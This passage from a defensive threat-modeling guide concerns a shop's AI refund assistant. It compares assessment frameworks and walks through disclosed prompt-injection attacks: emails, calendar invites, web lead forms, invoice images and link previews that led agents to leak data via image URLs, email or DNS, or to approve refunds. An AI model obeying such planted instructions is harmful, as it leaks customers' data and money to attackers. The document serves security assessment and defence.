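| Refund call | Assistant to the shop's money | Up to $500 goes to a stranger, and the record names only the assistant | Elevation of privilege; repudiation |
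| Email | Shop to the public | A message in the shop's name contains another customer's data or a fraudster's text | Information disclosure; spoofing |

A single attack usually spans several rows. In the attachment case, the text enters the context window, the model generates a refund call, and the software pays the refund. Even if the earlier steps succeed, the shop can stop the attack at the refund call by checking that the money is going to the account that paid for the order.

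AWS also suggests prioritizing a control that recurs across many threats. In the shop's table, that control is a check, made outside the model, that each tool call concerns the logged-in customer. It applies to the tool request, the lookup, the refund and the email.

Judgment manipulation does not fit neatly into this table. An assessor could classify the flattering covering letter as tampering with the model's decision, although nobody has altered any data. But STRIDE might not have led the assessor to consider such an attack.

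### Lists made for language models

In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) concedes that STRIDE may not always cover the threats particular to language models. He keeps it for the system as a whole and adds eight prompts for finding threats in the parts that contain a model. Their initials spell the name: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases.

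The covering letter is an example of prompt injection. One of Shostack's examples is an expense claim that comes with an anecdote in favour of approving such claims. Hallucination, the production of false statements, would cover an assistant that promises refunds the policy doesn't offer. Anthropomorphization means treating the model as a person, as a developer does when they add a prohibition to the system prompt and expect the model to obey as an employee would. Non-explainability becomes a problem when a customer asks why the shop refused a refund, because the model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

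Under training issues, Shostack cites research that found poisoning a model takes roughly 250 documents across a wide range of model sizes. The shop can't change the training data, but it can consider the risk when choosing a model. Over-reliance means accepting the model's results because checking them takes time or money. Missing security engineering is a catch-all for ordinary faults, which would include the shared service credential. Biases could lead the assistant to refuse some groups of customers more often than others.

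Shostack intends these to help assessors find specific threats and doesn't want them to worry about filing each threat under the right heading. Most of these threats can cause harm without an attacker. A penetration test limited to what an attacker can do would therefore leave out invented refund policies and biased refusals, and the shop would have to decide who else examines them.

In *Agentic AI* (2025), OWASP, a nonprofit community that publishes security guidance, lists 17 threats involving AI agents, numbered T1 to T17. They include memory poisoning, tool misuse, stolen agent identities and attacks that overwhelm the people meant to approve an agent's actions. Assessors follow a decision path, starting with whether the agent works out its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory.

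For the shop, the most useful entry is tool misuse, which OWASP defines as manipulating an agent into abusing tools within its authorized permissions. A refund to a stranger fits that definition exactly. OWASP also describes a scenario close to the shop's, in which an attacker plants a false refund policy in memory that several customer service agents share. If the shop assistant keeps no memory, the nearest equivalent to that shared memory is the help articles. Three entries don't apply because they concern systems with several agents.

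The document omits general threats, which OWASP's other lists cover, so an assessor who used it alone would miss many threats. It is also easy to confuse with the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published the same month.

MAESTRO, a more extensive method presented in Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), divides an agent's technology into seven layers. From bottom to top, they are the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance (which cuts across the others), and the ecosystem in which agents interact with users and one another. Assessors break the system down by layer, work through a list of threats for each, and then look for attacks that cross layers. They then rate the risks, plan controls, and monitor for new threats.

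In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, the attacker uses a weakness in the infrastructure to get into a running agent and corrupts the agent's data, which corrupts the next update of the model. That last step wouldn't work at the shop, which doesn't train its model, and the threats to agent marketplaces and pricing don't apply there either. But Huang's monitoring layer includes data leaking through logs and dashboards, a threat missing from the shop's map. If the shop logs the model's inputs and outputs, as David C advises, those logs will contain customers' records.

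In June, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open review. It expands the framework from seven layers to ten. According to the alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution; and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability.

| Method | Where the assessor looks | What it could add to the shop's assessment |
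|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Every element or flow in the system | The shared credential, missing records of who did what |
| PHANTOM-B | Each part that contains a language model | Invented policies, persuasive letters, biased refusals |
| OWASP's agentic list | The agent's planning, memory, tools and identity, and the people overseeing it | Misuse of permitted tools, a clerk swamped with approvals |
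| MAESTRO | Each layer of the technology, then attacks across layers | Customer records in monitoring logs, tampered server software |

### Whether the diagram needs more layers

Shostack holds that ordinary data flow diagrams can show language models and MCP servers without being extended. Huang's method starts by dividing the system into layers, because Huang sees gaps in existing frameworks. Huang argues that STRIDE doesn't address attacks on machine learning and deals poorly with the unpredictable behaviour of autonomous agents and their effects on one another.

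Huang and Shostack disagree less than it seems. Huang mostly complains about which threats a method brings to mind, and Shostack accepts that STRIDE needs help there. They still disagree about whether assessors need a different way of dividing up the system before they start looking for threats.

Researchers haven't agreed on whether system diagrams should include AI-specific assets, such as prompts or trained models. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight published methods for systems that use machine learning or generative AI. Four add these assets to the diagram, three use ordinary diagrams, and one doesn't specify.

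Shostack seems to be right about what a diagram can express. The shop's map needed no new symbols, and Nagaraja and Bahsi drew model updates and performance monitoring as ordinary processes and stores. Huang's layers help assessors remember to draw those parts, since someone who traces a single customer request may never come across the monitoring system. Assessors can get that benefit by reading through the layers as a checklist before they draw. Neither approach fully captures an agent that picks its tools as it goes, because a diagram shows where data could travel but not the order in which the agent will send it there.

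Opinions of MAESTRO vary by source, and none of those below comes from a test of whether it finds more threats than other methods. Shostack rates the effort of learning MAESTRO "very high" and that of learning his own method, PHANTOM-B, "low", but marks MAESTRO's level of detail "not evaluated". OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE, but chose not to follow any particular methodology because methodologies can deter newcomers. In *Taking Maestro in Stride*, the security testing firm Bishop Fox applies MAESTRO to an agent that books flights using company records and outside vendors, and judges that it works well there.

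### Evidence that the methods work

A fair test would count what analysts find and what they miss. Let *TP* be the number of real threats on a team's list, *FP* the number of listed threats that aren't real, and *FN* the number of real threats the team missed. Then

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*) and recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*).

Recall matters more for scoping, because testers are unlikely to look for a threat that nobody listed. But researchers need a complete list of the real threats to calculate recall, and nobody has one for a new application. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), a paper on threat modeling for applications built on language models, notes that the field has no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. Some experiments don't measure recall. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), for instance, measured productivity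 and precision, which don't reflect the threats that the analysts missed.

Most of the controlled work predates language model applications. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study with the car industry, shows that simple threat counts can be misleading. A team using STRIDE documented 27 threats, while a team using eSTRIDE, a variant meant to keep the list short, documented 13. The researchers set aside 15 of the STRIDE team's threats because they lacked an attack scenario or a vulnerability. Of the STRIDE team's 12 remaining threats, 4 were high priority, compared with 8 of the eSTRIDE team's 13. Only one team used each method, so the difference could come from the people rather than the methods. Still, the discarded threats are a good reason to write each threat out in full, as AWS does.

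Other studies of STRIDE have had mixed results. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes research in which students using it did relatively well on precision and recall but worked slowly. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a study by Scandariato and colleagues that also found the method time-consuming, but found that it tended to miss threats. Alternatives haven't clearly done better. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) summarizes an experiment in which analysts found more threats with attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps, than with misuse cases, which describe how someone might abuse a system. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

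Even the diagram's value is uncertain. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues report that, in work by Mbaka and colleagues, written descriptions of the system and its threats were sometimes more useful than diagrams for judging whether an analysis was complete. The shop should therefore keep its assumptions and threat statements with the diagram.

Studies of language model applications are fewer and weaker. Nagaraja and Bahsi showed that an assessor can apply STRIDE to such an application, and they worked through one example of each kind of element in detail. They didn't check the threats they identified against flaws in a running system or compare them with the results of another method.

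Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues came closer to a comparison by applying three methods to a real company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports. The system has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties, and its use of attachments makes it similar to the shop assistant. The researchers focused on the parts that use generative AI and compared each method's threats with the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications. The methods found different threats and were of limited help with supply chains and with security problems that involve people.

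This is evidence that the choice of method affects the list. It doesn't show which list is better, because a method can match OWASP's categories without finding an exploitable flaw. The three methods also didn't include plain STRIDE, PHANTOM-B, MAESTRO or OWASP's agentic list. Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods for usefulness and effort after reading a report on the results, but they hadn't carried out the analyses themselves.

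Automation has been tested even less. Jedrzejewski and colleagues want to use a language model to generate threat models and keep them up to date. In an early trial, they gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo a description of a simple application and requested a threat model. The reply gave the option of covering the whole system or a single component, and included a question about which threat list to use. They found this encouraging but didn't report how many real threats the model identified, and it is now several generations old. Shostack recalls a student who called a diagram made by a language model "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which would have left an assessor who started from it with no boundary crossings to examine.

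There is little evidence that any of these methods leads to better findings. None of the studies tracked teams through testing to compare how many exploitable flaws they found using different methods, or no method. Until one does, it is reasonable to choose based on effort. The shop could draw an ordinary diagram, apply STRIDE to all of it and PHANTOM-B to the model, then check OWASP's list for anything missing. A full MAESTRO analysis would take more effort, and nothing in these studies suggests it would find more in a system with one agent and a rented model.

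The shop could also add a column to its table for threats that someone has already carried out. This would help its assessors decide what to test first, though an empty cell may only mean that nobody has tried the attack. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out that a documented threat to agents has not necessarily been demonstrated. Its review retained 22 studies that ran at least one concrete attack on a language model agent, described it adequately and released some of their materials. The number of known attacks is larger, since many studies release no materials.

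## Listing untrusted inputs: what disclosed vulnerabilities show

A system map begins with the people and parts that the assessors already know about, so it can miss a source of text that nobody thought of as an input. Assessors can catch such a source by working backward from the context window as the model receives it, asking how each piece of text got there and who could have written it.

### Working backward from the context window

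The assessors start by searching the application's code for every place that adds text to the context window. In the shop assistant, one such place copies in the text of an attachment, which is a file in the ticket store that a customer uploaded through a form. The customer may not have written the document, though. It could be a courier's damage report or a PDF that a stranger sent to the customer. The assessors trace each piece of text back until they reach a person or an outside organization. The trace often branches because several people can write to the same store.

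This list supplies the *W* in the reachability rule, the set of everyone who can get text into the context window. If *S* is the set of sources and *w*(*s*) is everyone who can write to source *s*, then

*W* = ⋃ *w*(*s*), taken over every *s* in *S*.

Forgetting a source that only two developers can edit changes *W* very little compared with forgetting a public web form, which leaves out nearly everyone on the internet.

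For each source, the assessors record who can write to it, when its text reaches the model, whether the text persists, and whether anyone sees it. Testers use the timing to work out what has to happen before an attack can run. A chat message reaches the model at once, but an email may sit in a mailbox until someone asks a question that retrieves it. Text that persists can affect many conversations, including some after the attacker has gone. The assessors record whether anyone sees the text because people can't report or refuse something they never see.

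Bahmad calls the text that enters during processing the least observable layer and the one testers skip most often. Testers can watch the user's message and the final answer because both cross the application's API, but the assembled context window doesn't cross it.

Reading the shop's own code may not be enough, since a software library can also add text. A simple check is to put a harmless, unusual word in each source, use the application normally, and search the logged context windows for the word. If it appears, that source reaches the model, even if the diagram doesn't show it. If it doesn't appear, the source may still reach the model, because the retrieval step may have picked other documents during the test.

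### A catalogue of sources

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues published an early catalogue of attacks, organized by how the attacker's text reaches the model. An attacker can leave the text where the application will retrieve it, such as on a web page or in a code repository. An attacker can also email it or trick users into pasting it into the chat. To make the text harder to spot, the attacker can hide it in an image or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.

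The researchers tried many of these routes on mock applications that served prepared content, so the results show that the attacks were possible, not how likely they were. In one application, the assistant could save notes between sessions, and a planted instruction made it save part of the attack. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, which reactivated the attack. The researchers also found that text planted in the comments of a software package could influence GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, though this worked much less well inside larger programs.

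In tests on Bing Chat, text that the product normally blocked in the chat box got through when it arrived on a web page. This gap is still worth checking for, so an assessor who finds a filter should ask which input sources it covers.

| Source | Who may be able to write there | What assessors may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | Anyone with access to the chat, including a thief in someone else's account | Text that the user pasted, or that a link supplied |
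| Uploaded files | The uploader and the document's author | Words inside pictures, hidden text, file names |
| Retrieved documents | Everyone with editing rights to the store | Suppliers, former staff, automatic imports |
| Email and calendar entries | Anyone who knows the address | Subject lines and event titles |
| Web pages | The site's owner, commenters, advertisers | Page titles, descriptions and link previews |
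| Tickets and web forms | Anyone at all, if the form is public | Long free-text fields that staff only skim |
| Code comments | Contributors to any package the project uses | Files that a programming tool collects on its own |
| Logs | Anyone whose actions the system records | User names and error text that an outsider typed |
| Tool results | Whoever supplies the data behind the tool | Error messages |
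| Stored memory | Anyone who could influence an earlier conversation | Text that survives a reset |
| Messages from other agents | Everyone who can write to those agents' inputs | A stranger's text, passed along as an agent's output |

Tool descriptions belong on the list as well, because they enter the context window with everything else.

### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material from their mailboxes, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organization can use it. In 2025 Aim Labs, now Cato AI Labs, published EchoLeak, an attack that began with an ordinary email from outside. The attacker could send the email from any address (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

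The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something related to it. The retrieval step then copied the email into the context window. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many workplace topics. Retrieval systems often split a long document into chunks and index each one separately, so one email could match many questions.

The planted instructions made Copilot take the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image. When the answer appeared, the employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the data out. Microsoft allowed images only from an approved list of sites, but a Teams service on that list would fetch any address it received, including one on the attacker's server. The attack could have exposed anything in the context, including earlier chat messages and retrieved files.

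A typical map places the mailbox inside the trust boundary, as one of the company's own data stores. This is correct for read access, since outsiders can't open the mailbox, but not for write access, since they can put text in it by sending email. The map omits the outside sender, who should appear with an arrow running through the mailbox to the model.

Ravia calls EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the victim never has to open a link, but the victim still has to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral's (2025) case study of the attack, *EchoLeak*, explicitly assumes an employee who consults Copilot at least occasionally. Testers who send the attack email and watch for an immediate effect could therefore wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

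According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim Labs had a working attack in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against customers. Ravia believes no customer setting would have prevented the attack. A company assessing its own use of Copilot could have listed outside email as an input, but it would have had to rely on Microsoft to fix the flaw.

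### A calendar invitation to Gemini

Google's Gemini assistants can read a user's calendar. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker needs only the victim's email address and puts instructions in the title of a meeting invitation. Whether the event then appears on the calendar depends on whether the user has chosen to accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after replying to them.

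The invitation's title reached the model when the user asked about upcoming events. A separate calendar agent passed its output to Gemini's main model, which could call on other agents. In one demonstration on an Android phone, the main model sent the titles of six of the user's meetings to a server the researchers controlled by opening a web address that contained them. Other invitations caused Gemini to open the windows in a home or start a Zoom video call.

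Google had partly separated the agents. Only the main model could start another agent, and each agent's working context stayed private. But the calendar agent's output still contained the attacker's text, and the main model had to read that output to answer the user. A map of the system needs separate entries for the event title and the message between agents, with the sender of the invitation listed as a writer of both, because the message could easily be mistaken for harmless internal traffic.

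In several demonstrations, the harmful action came on a later turn, when the user thanked the assistant, so a tester who stopped after the first answer would have missed it.

Nassi and colleagues described 14 scenarios. For one of them, disinformation planted in long-term memory, they relied on someone else's earlier demonstration. They reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and Google then added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injections. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on their own accounts.

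### Three leaks through public lead forms

Salesforce sells software that businesses use to keep records of customers and sales prospects. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's website and saves whatever a visitor types as a new record. Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent platform, can then read those records.

In July 2025 Noma Security reported a flaw in this arrangement that it named ForcedLeak. As The Hacker News (2025) describes it, anyone could fill in the form and put instructions in its Description field. The instructions reached the model when an employee asked Agentforce to process the new lead. The agent then looked up other customer data and sent it out in a request for an image. The request went to a domain that was still on Salesforce's approved list, although its registration had expired and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw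 in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* gives the Description field's length as 42,000 characters, which left plenty of room for instructions.

Salesforce took back the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside an approved list. In April 2026 another security firm, Capsule Security, disclosed PipeLeak, which also began with a public lead form. HALOCK's *The AI and Copilot Risks Your Organization Needs to Understand* reports that in this attack the agent emailed the data to the attacker. When Capsule retested after Salesforce's first fix, it found that the email route still worked through a feature called Custom Topics.

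A third attack, SalesBleed, followed in September. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity Labs planted instructions through Web-to-Lead forms and extracted company names and deal sizes. The attack got around the approved list by using DNS, the system computers use to look up domain names. A lookup can carry data in the name itself, and the request eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. Zenity told Salesforce in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the flaw on August 18.

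The attacks sent data out by different routes (an image request, an email and a DNS lookup), but the attacker's text came in through the same kind of public form each time. Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak and SalesBleed by blocking the routes out. It could hardly stop the form from accepting strangers' text, since a lead form exists to collect it. An assessor should therefore keep a public form on the list of untrusted inputs even after the vendor has patched every known attack that used it.

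A typical map omits the anonymous visitor who wrote part of a customer record. It shows the agent reading from a store labelled "customer records", which sounds like the company's own data. Maps of other products can have the same omission. HALOCK also describes ShareLeak, in which Capsule, without needing to log in, used a Microsoft SharePoint form to make an agent email customer data to an outside address.

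### Text in pictures and links

In *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), Kroll, a consultancy that tests AI applications, describes a case very similar to the shop assistant. An unnamed retailer let customers request refunds by uploading a picture of a receipt or invoice. A model checked the picture against the purchase records, approved straightforward requests automatically and sent unusual ones to a person. The testers laid text over an invoice image, and the application approved the refund without manual review.

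The customer wrote the input, and money left the system through the process the retailer had built to make payments. A map might well list "invoice image" as an input and still miss the problem, because people tend to think of a picture as evidence rather than text. Three years earlier, Greshake and colleagues had built an example of instructions hidden in an image. Kroll's account is short and protects its client, so it omits how many attempts the testers needed.

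Links can also carry an attack. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that a single crafted link could make Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, send out company data. Anyone who can get a link to an employee would then count as someone who can write to the assistant's input. An assessor who starts a map of inputs with the chat box would probably treat everything that arrives through it as the employee's own words.

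PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a no-click leak from the same assistant. Work tickets and internal documents reached the attacker's logs despite the controls organizations could place on Rovo's web searches.

### A harmless answer and a hidden leak

In most of these cases the user had little chance of noticing the attack. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) measured how often that happens under controlled conditions. It studied what it calls implicit prompt injection, in which the injected text enters through something the software does automatically. Its example is the link preview. When a message contains a web address, many assistants fetch the page and copy its title and description into the context window, although the user may never see either.

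The researchers built a small agent around a 7-billion-parameter open model, qwen2.5:7b, and put a secret in its context. The user always made the same harmless request, to summarize a page. The researchers planted instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instructions told it to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

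Their main measure was the share of runs in which at least one request reached the attacker's server:

*P*(egress) = runs with such a request / all runs = 423 / 480 ≈ 88%.

In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server. Attacks that sent the secret whole succeeded in 238 of 240 runs, and those that sent it in pieces succeeded in 185 of 240. When the agent went straight to the page and sent the secret whole, the instructions worked every time, whether they were in the title or the body. An assessor who lists "web page" but considers only the visible article therefore misses the title, where instructions worked equally well.

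In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless, so anyone who judged the agent only by its answers would have missed about 400 of the 423 leaks. When the shop agrees on the terms of a test, its assessors should ask for a record of outgoing network requests and tool calls as well as the conversations.

The team also compared defences, using 30 runs for each. A stricter system prompt reduced successful attacks from 30 to 20. Marking the page's text as untrusted, which Reddy and Gujral recommend after EchoLeak, made no difference on its own. A list of approved domains stopped every leak, even though the agent still tried to send the data each time. The attacker's domain in that test was not on the list, but in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, data leaked through approved domains.

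The 88% shouldn't be read as a forecast for a commercial product. The model was small, the system prompt was minimal, and the researchers had placed the secret where the agent could easily use it. They suggest that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Anthropic's 2.0% figure for Opus 5 is evidence against this, although that benchmark measured something different. Some of the results on split secrets look wrong. By the study's own definition, the share of runs that leak something in the first three requests can't be lower than the share that leak something in the first one, yet the study reports 15.8% for the first three and 26.3% for the first.

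### What disclosures can't tell an assessor

A single disclosed vulnerability is enough to put the kind of source it involved on the list of untrusted inputs, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is. To calculate that, researchers would need to know how many applications were examined and how many had the weakness. Disclosures reveal only some of the vulnerable applications, and not how many were examined.

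Disclosed vulnerabilities are also a skewed sample. Researchers have good reason to study products that millions of people use, and an attack on Copilot makes the news when one on a small shop's assistant wouldn't. In December 2026, TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also reported three similar methods, known together as ReLeak. Failed attempts are rarely reported. None of the cases above involved log files, which may mean that logs are hard to exploit or that fewer people have tried. Several of the firms that publish these findings also sell tests or protective software, so they gain when the danger seems widespread.

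ForcedLeak scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a common scale for how serious a flaw is, but the score doesn't measure how many companies were affected. According to Salesforce Ben, Noma said that any organization using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on might have been affected. That describes which organizations were exposed, but doesn't show whether any of them lost data.

Nassi and colleagues rated most of their scenarios "very likely" based on how easy the attacks are, but an easy attack may still be rare. The rating averages six scores from 0 to 3. By their description, a typical attack scores 3 for ordinary equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for needing only an email address, 3 for preparation time and 2 for depending on a routine user action. The average is 15/6 = 2.5, just above their threshold of 2.4.

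*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These pages are evidence of attempted attacks outside the laboratory, but they don't establish that any agent has paid. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counts four research teams that broke agents within ten days in July 2026, including one attack that used poisoned memory.

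### The shop assistant's inputs

The following table shows where the contents of the shop assistant's context window come from. It relies on the assumptions the shop recorded with its system map.

| Source | Who can write there | When it reaches the model | How long it persists | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | The shop's developers | Every call | Until a developer changes it | Developers |
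| Text the provider adds | The model provider | Every call | Until the provider changes it | Perhaps nobody at the shop |
| Customer's message | The customer, or a thief in the account | At once | The whole conversation | The customer |
| Ticket text | The customer who opened it, or a thief in the account | When the assistant reads the ticket | As long as the shop keeps the ticket | Staff, if they open it |
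| Attachment text | The customer, or whoever wrote the document | When the software copies it in | As long as the shop keeps the file | Perhaps nobody, if the text is hidden |
| Help articles | Staff with editing rights | When a question matches | Until someone edits the article | Staff and customers |
| Account record | The customer for some fields, staff for others | On every lookup | Until someone changes the field | Staff who open the record |
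| Results of refunds and emails | The shop's code, plus outside payment and mail services | After each call | The rest of the conversation | Usually nobody |
| Earlier turns, or a summary of them | The model, drawing on every source above | Each later call | The rest of the conversation | Only someone who reads the logs |

The table adds several writers to the earlier list, which had only customers, the people who wrote their documents, and the staff who edit help articles. An outside payment service can return an error message, and the shop's software will copy it into the context window like any other tool result. A colleague who can't edit help articles may still be able to type a note into an account record.

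Attachments should be tested first because a stranger can write one, it stays in the ticket store, and the harmful part may be invisible to anyone who opens the file. The account record is easier to overlook, but if a customer typed an instruction into a delivery note during a conversation, every later lookup of that account would return it.

Some cells depend on facts that the assessors must still check with the shop's developers. A customer with a broken kettle will probably attach a photograph, and if the software reads words in pictures, Kroll's refund case applies directly. If every email to the shop's support address opens a ticket, anyone can write ticket text, even without an account. If the ticket software previews links, the owner of any linked page can write ticket text too.

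The table has no rows for calendars, code comments, stored memory or other agents, because the assistant doesn't use them. The assessors should record that reason next to the table so that a developer who later gives the assistant stored memory knows to add a row.

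## Tool permissions and credentials: code audits and breaches

The table of inputs gives the assessors *W*, the first half of the reachability rule. They also need *R*, what the tools will do when the model calls them. Assessors measure *R* as a blast radius, which is everything an attacker could read, change or spend if a successful attack gave them full control of the model's output.

### Listing tools and credentials

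Assessors should list the tools from the code that runs them. A line in the system prompt such as "never refund more than $100" may influence the model, but it doesn't stop the software from refunding $500. For each tool, the assessors record its effect, the arguments the model fills in, and whether the shop can undo the effect.

| Tool | Effect | Arguments from the model | Can the shop undo it? |
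|---|---|---|---|
| Account lookup | Reads a customer's record | Account number | No, once an outsider has the data |
| Refund | Spends the shop's money | Amount up to $500, destination account | Only if the recipient or a bank returns the money |
| Email | Sends a message in the shop's name | Recipient, text | No |

The last column shows where an alert would help. The shop might still save the money if it is alerted to a suspicious refund, but an alert about an email can only help it identify whom to warn. If the model can also choose which ticket to open, reading tickets is a fourth tool, and the blast radius includes other customers' complaints too.

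For each credential, the assessors record the identity it represents, its scopes (the operations it permits) and its lifetime. The shop's service credential represents the assistant and gives access to all 40,000 accounts. The assessors would have to ask the developers whether and when it expires. The shop also holds a key to the model provider's API and may hold others for its outside payment and mail services.

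In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman, an instructor at the security training company SANS, recommends an inventory of every credential an agent holds because agents accumulate access. Hartman's example is an agent that reads cloud metrics, queries a database, opens tickets and posts chat messages. Each of its four credentials may be suitably narrow, but whoever controls the agent gets access to all four services.

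### Types of agent credential

Many of these credentials follow OAuth, a standard that lets one service act for a user on another without learning the user's password. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, explains that OAuth was designed for human users. Developers who use it unchanged for agents tend to let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a broad, permanent key. The review describes two alternatives.

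| Credential | Whom the account system sees | What a thief could do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The assistant | Everything the key permits, until someone revokes it |
| The customer's own token, reused by the agent | The customer | Whatever that customer could do, until the token expires |
| On-behalf-of token | The customer and the assistant, named separately | Whatever the token permits for that customer, until it expires |
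| Reference to a credential in a vault | Depends on the credential that the vault uses | Only what the vault will do for whoever presents the reference |

The agent gets an on-behalf-of token by presenting its own credential and the customer's token to an authorization server. The new token names both the agent and the customer. This would also solve the shop's repudiation problem on the system map, since the account system could record which customer was behind each lookup.

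With a vault, the agent never holds the underlying credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary keeps the credentials, checks that the agent has permission for an operation, and then performs it itself.

Hartman proposes a broker of this general kind that issues tokens for one task at a time. In the cloud example, the agent would get a token that can only read metrics and expires after 60 seconds. Hartman argues that an attacker who hijacked the agent at that moment would have nothing else to steal. But the hijacked agent could still request the next token, and the broker would issue it if the request looked normal. The proposal includes human approval for riskier requests, but Hartman reports no test of how well the broker distinguishes normal requests from hostile ones.

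### Chains of tools

A tool that seems harmless can create a risk when combined with another, so the assessors check whether each tool's output could be passed as an argument to other tools. In the shop, a lookup tool returns a customer's address and order history, and the email tool accepts any text and any recipient. Together, they let an attacker outside the shop read its customer records, which neither tool allows alone.

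A chain can also lead back to the assistant. If email to the support address opens a ticket, the assistant could email the planted text to that address, and it would come back as a new ticket. The attack could then continue in a new conversation after the shop had closed the original one.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) find it useful to draw authority and information as separate graphs. The authority graph records who may act for whom, and the information graph records where content came from and where it can go. An assessor with only the authority graph would see two permitted actions, a lookup and an email, and could easily miss the leak between them. The lookup tool belongs in both graphs because the assistant needs authority to call it and the record it returns may contain a stranger's text.

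### The shop's blast radius in numbers

If the assistant issued refunds at the maximum rate of $30,000 a minute and staff took ten minutes to stop it, the shop could lose $300,000. The shared credential also exposes all 40,000 accounts, instead of the single account a customer's own token would expose. If lookups were also limited to 60 a minute, copying every record would take about 11 hours.

Now suppose the shop adds controls outside the model, starting with payment code that rejects any destination except the account that paid for the order. A stranger with no orders can no longer collect anything. But the assistant could still make unwarranted refunds to past customers, one of whom may be the attacker, so the shop could lose $30,000 a minute as before.

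Next, the shop replaces the service credential with the customer's own token for both lookups and refunds. A conversation can now reach only one account, but a dishonest customer who bought a $40 kettle could still receive $500 sixty times a minute. Capping each refund at the price of the order reduces this to $40 × 60 = $2,400 a minute. Finally, the payment code keeps a running total of refunds for each order, so the customer can get back $40 only once.

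| Controls in place | Accounts exposed | Most the refund tool can pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | $30,000 a minute, to anyone |
| Fixed destination | 40,000 | $30,000 a minute, to past customers |
| Fixed destination and customer's token | 1 | $30,000 a minute, to that customer |
| The same, with each refund capped at the order's price | 1 | $2,400 a minute for a $40 order |
| The same, with a running total per order | 1 | $40 in all for that order |

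The remaining $40 is the ordinary kettle refund, which a customer who doesn't deserve it might still get by writing a persuasive letter. The email tool needs its own limit, because an assistant with access to every record could email all 40,000 customers in the shop's name. The software can prevent this by fixing the recipient as the logged-in customer.

Developers can easily forget the running total because every call it blocks looks acceptable by itself. Surapani and colleagues name limits on the combined effect of many permitted calls as one of the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) advises developers to store authorizations and execution counts outside the prompt, because retries and rollbacks can cut or replay the conversation. If the only record of a refund were in the context window and the software condensed the history,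 the assistant might issue it again.

### Capability gating and per-call authorization

All of these controls apply to the values in a call, such as the destination and the amount. Many applications have a simpler control, capability gating, in which the developers decide in advance which tools the agent may call. The shop assistant has no tool for deleting accounts, so no attachment can make it delete one. But it needs the refund tool, and capability gating that allows a $40 refund to a customer also allows a $500 refund to a thief.

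Per-call authorization checks, outside the model, whether each call is allowed with its actual values. Most software already checks the format of the arguments, but someone else's account number would pass that check because it has the right number of digits.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether popular software for building agents includes code that checks a tool call's actual values against a policy, using fixed rules, after the model produces the call and before the tool runs. The audit also required this check to be fail-closed, meaning that it refuses the call if the policy is missing or something goes wrong.

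Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, read the public source code of three products at fixed versions. None of them makes this check by default.

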